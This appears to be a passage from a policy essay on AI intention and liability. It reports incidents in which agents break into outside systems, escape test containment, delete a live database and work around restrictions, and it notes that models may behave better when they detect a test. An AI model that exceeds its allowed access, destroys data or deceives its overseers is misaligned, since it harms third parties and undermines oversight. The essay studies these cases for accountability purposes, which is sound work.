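The test detects purpose, but not recklessness or knowledge that harm is practically certain. In the plane bomb example, the bomber would still plant the bomb if the other ninety-eight passengers were going to die anyway. Their deaths were therefore not the aim, as the test correctly shows, but nobody would regard that as an excuse. Likewise, a system can be very dangerous without intending harm by this definition.

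Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, uses numbers to assess an autonomous system's behaviour after it has caused harm. The approach goes back to *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), by Cano Córdoba and colleagues. It compares the system's behaviour with the best and worst ways of bringing about the harmful event:

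agency = highest possible probability − lowest possible probability

intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Suppose a car could make the chance of a collision as high as 90% or as low as 10%. Its agency over the collision is the difference, 0.8. If it drives in a way that gives a 20% chance of a collision, its intention quotient is (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.13. If the chance is 85%, the quotient is about 0.94, which is much stronger evidence that the car was trying to crash.

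One accident may not be enough to infer intention, as the Uber crash shows. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could do almost nothing to avoid Elaine Herzberg, so its agency was close to zero and the quotient would mean little. Several seconds earlier, the car had much more influence, and continuing straight ahead was close to the most effective way of hitting her. Its quotient would probably have been high then, but a car that had failed to recognise her would also have continued straight ahead.

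Cano Córdoba therefore generates alternative versions of the events. If investigators move the pedestrian to the left in a simulation, a car trying to hit her should steer left. The software's mistakes suggest that the Uber car would have stayed in its lane.

### Applying the tests to five systems

The table applies the tests of Kenton, Ward and their colleagues to each system as it ran, excluding its developers and any later retraining. "Recorded" means investigators or experimenters observed the behaviour. "Inferred" means the answer follows from published accounts of how the system worked.

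| System | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | Would it act differently if the outcome were already guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's router | No. It sent the same orders whatever they achieved (inferred). | No. It kept buying and selling after it had completed customers' orders (recorded). |
| Robodebt's software | No. Its calculation took no account of what the bills led to (inferred). | No. It would have calculated the same false debts (inferred). |
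| X's ranked feed | No, until the company retrains it or changes the formula (inferred). | Yes for replies, but no for anger (inferred). |
| Uber's test car | Only partly. It planned new paths when its predictions changed (recorded), but it relied on fixed rules about how to do so (inferred). | No. A guaranteed collision would have given it no new reason to leave its path (inferred). |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, at least sometimes. It changed its approach when a line in the record said that the system was live (recorded). | Probably yes for access to the outside database, but probably no for the harm to its owner (inferred). |

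Knight's router is the clearest case because the situation Ward and colleagues ask us to imagine really occurred. Customers already had their shares, and the router kept sending orders. Power Peg with its original counter would have come closer to passing the intention test, but it would still have failed the agency test, as a thermostat does. Knight lost its money after the program had become less goal-directed than its designers meant it to be.

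For Robodebt, the intention test is more informative when applied to the government. Ministers would probably not have needed the scheme if the expected savings had been guaranteed from another source, which suggests that their aim was to save money. They would still have had a reason to run it if false debts had been guaranteed anyway, so the test supports the conclusion that they did not run it in order to bill innocent people. The test does not show whether they knew they were billing innocent people.

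The feed's output follows from its formula. Suppose a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, and nothing else counts. Suppose also that an insulting post has a 10% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like, while a friendly post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like.

| Post | Normal score | Score if a reply is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 27 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 2.75 | 27 × 1 + 0.05 = 27.05 |
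| Friendly | 27 × 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.94 | 27 × 1 + 0.40 = 27.40 |

The feed normally ranks the insulting post first, but it would rank the friendly one first if the user were certain to reply to either. In a very thin sense, then, the feed promotes the insult in order to get a reply. If the user were certain to be angry, the ranking would not change, because anger is not in the formula. The feed on its own fails the test for agency, so calling even its promotion of the insult to get a reply an intention would be misleading without this explanation.

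The entries for Mythos 5 are the most important and the least certain. In Anthropic's experiments, telling the model plainly that the outside systems were real affected its behaviour much more than signs alone did. Whether it passes the test for agency therefore depends on how it learns that its actions would have different effects.

Mythos 5 would have had no obvious reason to publish harmful software if it already had the access it was seeking. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model probably intended to get into the database as a means of finding the flag. It probably did not intend to harm the company that owned the database, because guaranteeing that harm would not have helped it finish the exercise. A direct test would rerun the episode with the access or the flag already supplied. The test would also have to account for the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated,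 since Anthropic had asked it to break into a fake database.

Of these five failures, only the Mythos 5 incident is hard to explain without something like an intention. The intention that best explains it is the narrow one of finishing the assigned task.

### What incident collections show

Five cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens. Larger collections are more helpful, although they classify cases for other purposes.

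Hoffmann concludes from the AI Incident Database that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a system is. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose software. In one case, an organisation that ran an English test for immigrants to Britain used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers accepted this and declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

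Hoffmann also classified a random sample of 200 incidents. In 89 of them, the AI system had made an error, malfunctioned, become less reliable or produced biased results. The categories for intentional harm refer only to what people intended, and in 48 incidents the available information did not show whether someone had designed the system to do harm or a user had misused it.

This is good evidence that a system does not need to be very capable to hurt people, but weaker evidence about how much capability matters. Hoffmann read the cases rather than calculating a correlation, and a database of incidents does not record how often people used each system without harm. Simple software has been in use for longer and in more places, so it could account for most incidents even if each use were safer. The analysis also dates from October 2025, before the incidents in which agents entered other organisations'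 computers.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger collection, combining three public databases to identify 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100. The category for malicious actors and misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, contained 43% of the incidents. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves made up 13%.

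Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies had warned investors about these risks. Companies whose shares trade in the United States must tell the SEC about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after.

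The researchers classed 796 of the 1,901 incidents as system failures, which included false information, unreliable behaviour and attacks on AI systems. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in 67% of these, but in only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, for example by spreading disinformation. The researchers think companies mostly disclose a risk when it could cost them money, though they could not observe the costs directly. A lawsuit can matter to investors whether or not the software had a goal.

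This collection doesn't provide a reliable count of systems that pursued goals of their own. One of its 24 categories is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but the coding instructions give an agent that deletes files as an example of a different category, lack of capability or robustness. The Replit deletion would therefore probably count as unreliable software. The 1,901 incidents also leave out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused some of the most relevant incidents.

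An expert in another study put almost the same event in the opposite category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists between September and November 2025, using the same list of 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can change their answers in later rounds.

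One participant blamed the harm on values that people had built into a model, and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another expert disagreed, citing a coding agent that had deleted a table from a live database. This expert argued that the agent was pursuing a subtask it had set itself to reach a goal a person had given it, and that "that's still an AI goal". Neither expert seems to be wrong about what happened. They disagree about what should count as a goal, so documenting more incidents would not settle the matter.

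On average, the experts estimated about a 17% chance that AI systems that pursue conflicting goals would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Their estimate fell to 9% if governments and organisations took practical, affordable precautions. The experts disagreed a lot, especially about risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate, including conflicting goals and the welfare of AI systems. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

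The answers about welfare are particularly hard to interpret. None of the ten areas of harm on the survey's scale was harm to an AI system. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no such risk, but added that if this was wrong, the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming. Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most worrying risks. Saeri and colleagues left the welfare ratings out of their main results and warned readers not to treat low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

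### Over-reading and under-reading machines

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this as a new word, but she could have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

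Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers are repeating these mistakes. They criticise studies that rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper comparisons, or describe a model's behaviour with words like "wants" and "pretends" before showing that those words fit. Kozloski's evidence against Claude has some of these problems, since he had no comparison with what a merely careless agent would have done.

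This criticism is a reason to do better experiments, and Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident address it quite well. The conclusions would be stronger if an outside group repeated the work on other companies' models.

Software without feelings can still pursue a goal. Someone who thinks of an agent as only a text generator might not expect it to look for another route when a restriction blocks the first one, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

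Attributing beliefs to machines can lead people to underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it. Anthropic's July explanation was a claim about what its models believed, and it made their behaviour look more innocent than the September experiments did.

The harm a mistake does also depends on the decision. An engineer who wrongly expects an agent to work around a restriction may put an unnecessary lock on a database, whereas if the engineer wrongly assumes it won't, the agent may delete the data. Modest evidence of goal-directed behaviour is therefore enough to justify safeguards. Assigning blame requires stronger evidence, because a company that persuades people its software had a will of its own may escape questions about why it gave that software access to the database.

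## How law and regulators have responded

Most legal responses to unintended behaviour focus on the people and companies behind a system. If a driverless car injures someone, for example, a court can usually decide who should pay without asking whether the car had a goal. The nature of the machine matters more when a crime requires intent, or when somebody proposes to treat software as a legal person.

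### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming them would then be unjust, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do.

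The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing exactly what will happen. The owner of a guard dog can't say whom it will bite, but knows that dogs bite and chose to keep one. Likewise, Anthropic could not have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish harmful software in a public registry, but someone could have checked whether the exercise was connected to the internet.

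Courts have had little difficulty deciding who is responsible when the claim is for money. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt*, and the judges in *Quoine v B2C2* relied on what a programmer had known. Assigning responsibility is harder when people want someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher called this problem the retribution gap in 2016 and warned that it could lead people to look for scapegoats. The moral crumple zone is one way that could happen.

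### Judging the people behind a system

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They point out that if a rule applies only to someone who meant to do harm, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program.

Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a court does not have to know what anybody was thinking. They treat the program as a risky agent working for people, and argue that those people should not owe less care because they used software instead of an employee. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, for example, the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions against false statements,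 not whether the chatbot had lied.

The proposal's assumption about intentions is open to dispute, since by one formal definition, Mythos 5 probably did intend to get into an outside database. But the proposal would work even if the assumption were wrong, because a reasonable company should take precautions against an agent that might break into a database, whether or not the agent's state counts as an intention.

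Hilbert takes almost the opposite approach and looks for intention in every part of a system, but only human intention. He divides the development and use of a learned system into five layers:

- choosing the objective
- selecting the training data and feedback
- deploying the system for particular users, with or without safeguards
- giving it instructions
- watching for harm afterwards and correcting it

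For each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether the decision caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much blame that person or company should bear. The more specifically someone intended the harmful output, the more responsible they would be.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a die that always lands on six knows what the next roll will be, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the probabilities but is still responsible for that choice. If rolling five sixes in a row injured the player, a single player rolling five times would have a (1/6)^5, or one in 7,776, chance of being hurt. But if a million people each rolled five times, about 129 of them would be hurt. This is a good answer to Matthias, because a company that can't predict any particular accident may still be able to predict that some will happen.

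Hilbert's scheme has to use the word "intention" broadly, because a developer who forgot to test for something did not intend the omission. Hilbert therefore falls back on what the developer should have known, the kind of objective standard Ayres and Balkin recommend, so the two proposals would often lead to the same verdict. Hilbert's is more useful when one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it to the public, because a court then has to divide liability among them.

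He accepts that victims would still struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. He suggests presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show otherwise. He also draws on the American compensation program for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose. Roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

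### One injury under two kinds of liability

Suppose Maria uses an app that reminds her to take her blood pressure tablets. Its AI assistant wrongly tells her she has missed a dose, so she takes a second one, faints and breaks her hip. The injury costs her €40,000 in care and lost earnings.

Under fault-based liability, Maria must show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her fall. Courts have various ways to decide what counts as careless. One well-known formula comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

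cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that the app has 20,000 users, that a €50,000 check on its reminders would have prevented all such accidents, and that each accident would cost the victim as much as Maria's did.

| Chance of injury per user | Expected injuries | Expected harm | Was it careless to omit the check? | Maria receives under fault-based liability | Maria receives under strict liability |
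|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | €80,000 | Yes | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | €40,000 | No | Nothing | €40,000 |

Under strict liability, the company has to pay even if it was careful. Many people would find this fairer, because Maria's broken hip is the same in both rows. Strict liability does not necessarily prevent more accidents, because a company that expects to pay €40,000 still has no financial reason to spend €50,000 on a check. But it gives the company a reason to look for a cheaper precaution that no court would have thought to demand.

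Real courts rarely have such precise numbers, and victims normally still have to prove a defect under strict product liability. Neither system requires anyone to decide whether the assistant meant to deceive Maria.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985, and each member state must turn it into national law. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into use after 8 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially.

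Liability does not depend on fault (LexBlog, 2025), but Maria would still have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale.

Several provisions would make her case easier to prove:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
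- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, Maria only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- If the fault came from an update under the company's control, it can't defend itself by saying that the app was safe when Maria first got it.
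- The company can't use its terms and conditions to exclude liability.

The company could pay less, or nothing, if Maria was partly to blame, for instance because she had ignored a clear warning. It could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its own engineers' ignorance would not be enough, because the defence depends on what was knowable. The defence could bring back Matthias's gap for learned systems, because a company might argue that no existing test would have revealed how its model would behave. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith.

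The directive also covers only certain types of loss. The table shows whether some of the losses in earlier cases would be of a type it covers, if they had happened in the EU under the new rules. The victims would still have to prove a defect.

| Loss | Right kind of loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation injuries from the Therac-25 | Yes | They were physical injuries |
| Family photographs that Claude Cowork deleted | Yes | They were data that the owner did not use for work |
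| Jason Lemkin's database | No | A business used the data |
| Jake Moffatt's air fare | No | It was money lost without any injury or damage |
| Hugging Face's costs after OpenAI's models broke in | No | Only individual people can claim, not companies |

People who suffer other losses must rely on contracts or other national laws.

The change will also be gradual. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, explains that products already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by August 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress.

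### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This defence is much like the one the tribunal thought Air Canada was making.

AB 316 doesn't create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the injury, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A developer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but can still argue that no reasonable developer could have expected the agent to do what it did. For a highly unpredictable system, these two arguments could sound very similar, and judges will have to distinguish them.

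In 2022, the European Commission proposed a broader change to fault-based claims. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused its system's harmful output. This might have helped people whose losses the product rules don't cover, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by a hiring program.

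The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Such claims therefore still depend mostly on national law. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, a French-language report from the news agency AFP, describes how four members of the European Parliament have since criticised the EU for giving up on liability duties for AI providers.

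### Duties to report, explain and reconsider

Victims can be compensated only after the harm, and only if they find out what caused it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents promptly. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, says that since August the European Commission's AI Office has been checking whether developers keep large models under sufficient control.

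Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Most categories of incident are defined by their outcome, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. One is defined partly by the model's behavior, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

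The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police would probably not fit any of these categories, because it injured nobody and the model did not deceive Anthropic. A fixed reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay much, because most of it came before Anthropic found the tip.

Other duties protect people from decisions like those made by Michigan's MiDAS. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. When the law allows such a decision, the person can generally demand that a human reconsider it.

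An organisation might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. An official who checked Dutch childcare applications had only a risk score, so the tax authority might have struggled to give parents such an explanation.

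The AI Act contains further duties for high-risk systems, including some that help decide who gets a job or a benefit. But the EU has postponed these duties, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, explains.

### Crimes that require intent

When a civil court needs to find a bad state of mind, it looks for one in people and companies. Hilbert reports that in a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube, a jury found that their owners, Meta and Google, had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The jury did not have to consider whether a recommendation program had acted with malice.

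Criminal law leaves less room for this because many offences require a particular person to have had a particular intention. In Britain, for example, the basic hacking offence requires someone to intend to access a program or data, knowing that they have no permission. A criminal who tells an AI agent to hack into a bank meets that description, and the agent is a tool with no guilt of its own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets.

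The responsibility gap is widest for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models may have been trying to get in, but a court can't charge them, and nothing suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

Legislators could narrow this gap with an offence based on recklessness or negligence, such as testing an agent trained to attack computers without properly isolating it from the internet. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the developers knew or should have known. This becomes easier with every incident, because a company that has published reports of its agents working around restrictions can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger.

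Punishing the agent instead would achieve little. Deleting or retraining a model may well make people safer, but its developers can do either without a trial. There is also no good evidence that any of these systems would experience deletion or retraining as punishment.

### Proposals about legal personality

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Sentience doesn't determine legal personality, since companies are legal persons and dogs are not.

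In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because they thought the idea overestimated what robots could do. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use this status to avoid paying for the damage.

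That fear is reasonable. Suppose Maria's app were a legal person with €10,000 in its account. If only the app were liable, she would receive €10,000 for a €40,000 injury, while the company kept its profits. Compulsory insurance could cover the remaining €30,000, but insurance can cover a company's products just as well without making them legal persons. The Parliament rejected legal personality for AI systems in 2020.

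In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from marrying or owning property, and making people responsible for harm that AI causes.

The Ohio bill's rule on responsibility would work equally well without its declaration that AI systems are not sentient. Legislators can decide who pays for harm, but their vote can't determine whether a system is sentient. If a future system turned out to be able to suffer, the declaration would make it harder to protect without helping anyone injured by a machine.

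### Tracing an agent to its owner

None of these rules helps a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. The attack carried no label pointing to OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Human hackers are hard to trace as well, but agents make the problem more urgent because one operator can run a great many of them and they can harm strangers without anyone intending it. Chocron and colleagues propose a method for agents whose language model runs on a vendor's computers, as those of most of today's strongest agents do:

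1. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it. It might put a made-up reference number in a reply to the agent's email.
2. The agent passes the text to its language model, which leaves a copy of the code in the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body tells the vendor the code and roughly when the agent read it.
4. The vendor searches its logs for that period and identifies the customer's account.

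A false match is unlikely. A code with six random letters and digits has 36^6 possible values, or about 2.2 billion. Even if a million other conversations in the same period each contained such a code, the chance of a false match would be less than 0.05%.

A criminal could filter out strange codes before they reach the model, so in such cases the researchers hide the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing that information would prevent the agent from doing its job properly. In their experiments, simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and the hidden signals survived deliberate attempts to disguise them.

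The method can't trace agents that run entirely on their owner's computers. It also needs a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, and a way to show the agent the code. Identifying the account is only the start of an investigation, because its owner may be careless or malicious, or someone else may have hijacked the agent. But it would let the vendor stop the agent, which is often what the victim needs most.

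### Testing models before they cause harm

A company can compensate Maria without understanding why its assistant made a mistake, but regulators who want to prevent accidents have to find out how a model tends to behave.

This is one reason the AI Act's rules for the most capable models cover loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to consider whether a model tends to pursue goals harmfully, resist changes to its goals or disregard the law. The Italian site Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

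The AI Office can also evaluate models itself. Detailed rules on how developers must give it access and how it appoints independent experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The experts could change a model's situation and see what it does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, without having to decide whether it has real intentions. However, a model may behave unusually well if it detects signs of a test.

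### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people and that the Commission could interview companies' staff during investigations.

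On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

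In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not concluded that either company broke the law.

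The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with sales above €500 million. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could at most impose fines, not restrict a model in Europe. He seems to be wrong, because both the AI Act and Mondaq's account include a power to restrict a model's availability in serious cases. Scannell also said that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model over the internet.

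#### Whether the AI Act covers tests that go wrong

The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Scannell thinks it clearly applies. He told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test meant the company had put it into service.

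A Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said that this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission has several possible arguments:

- It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market.
- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data, which is an awkward description of an accident.
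- Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment, which would shift attention from the escaped agent to the company's precautions.

Focusing on precautions seems the most promising approach, particularly if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. For an unreleased model, Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, but the Commission's fits its purpose better, because a law about dangerous models would have an odd gap if it covered a chatbot but not an unreleased agent attacking a European company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions did not give companies enough certainty, and that the EU should change the law if the exemption is that broad.

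According to Euronews, the Commission compares these incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is helpful because people expect a laboratory to contain a virus even though the virus doesn't plan its escape. The dispute is about when a company's duties begin, so the answer would not depend on whether OpenAI's agents were trying to get out or got out by accident.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

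OpenAI also faces claims from people who blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and their claims were for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. None of these claims requires ChatGPT to have wanted anything. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hilbert writes that people have filed dozens of lawsuits linking AI chatbots to psychotic breakdowns and suicides, and several American states have also sued OpenAI.

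An important question in such cases is whether a chatbot's replies are part of a product or a form of speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. In a 2025 case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a federal judge said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Under the traditional test, protected expression requires an intention to convey a particular message. A company that wants this protection might have to claim the chatbot's messages as its own, which it may be reluctant to do if they encouraged a teenager to die. It could argue instead that the Constitution protects users' right to receive the messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.

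OpenAI has won at least one case that depended on fault. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Walters, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The journalist had also quickly realised that the accusation was false. As Ayres and Balkin recommend, the court examined the company's conduct and did not ask whether ChatGPT had known the truth. Under their approach, a company can be held liable, but it may still win if it was careful.

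Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The suit was brought under California's computer crime law, which mostly applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access to a computer without permission. If the case goes far enough, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI can have acted knowingly when its models broke in and its employees learned about it only afterwards.
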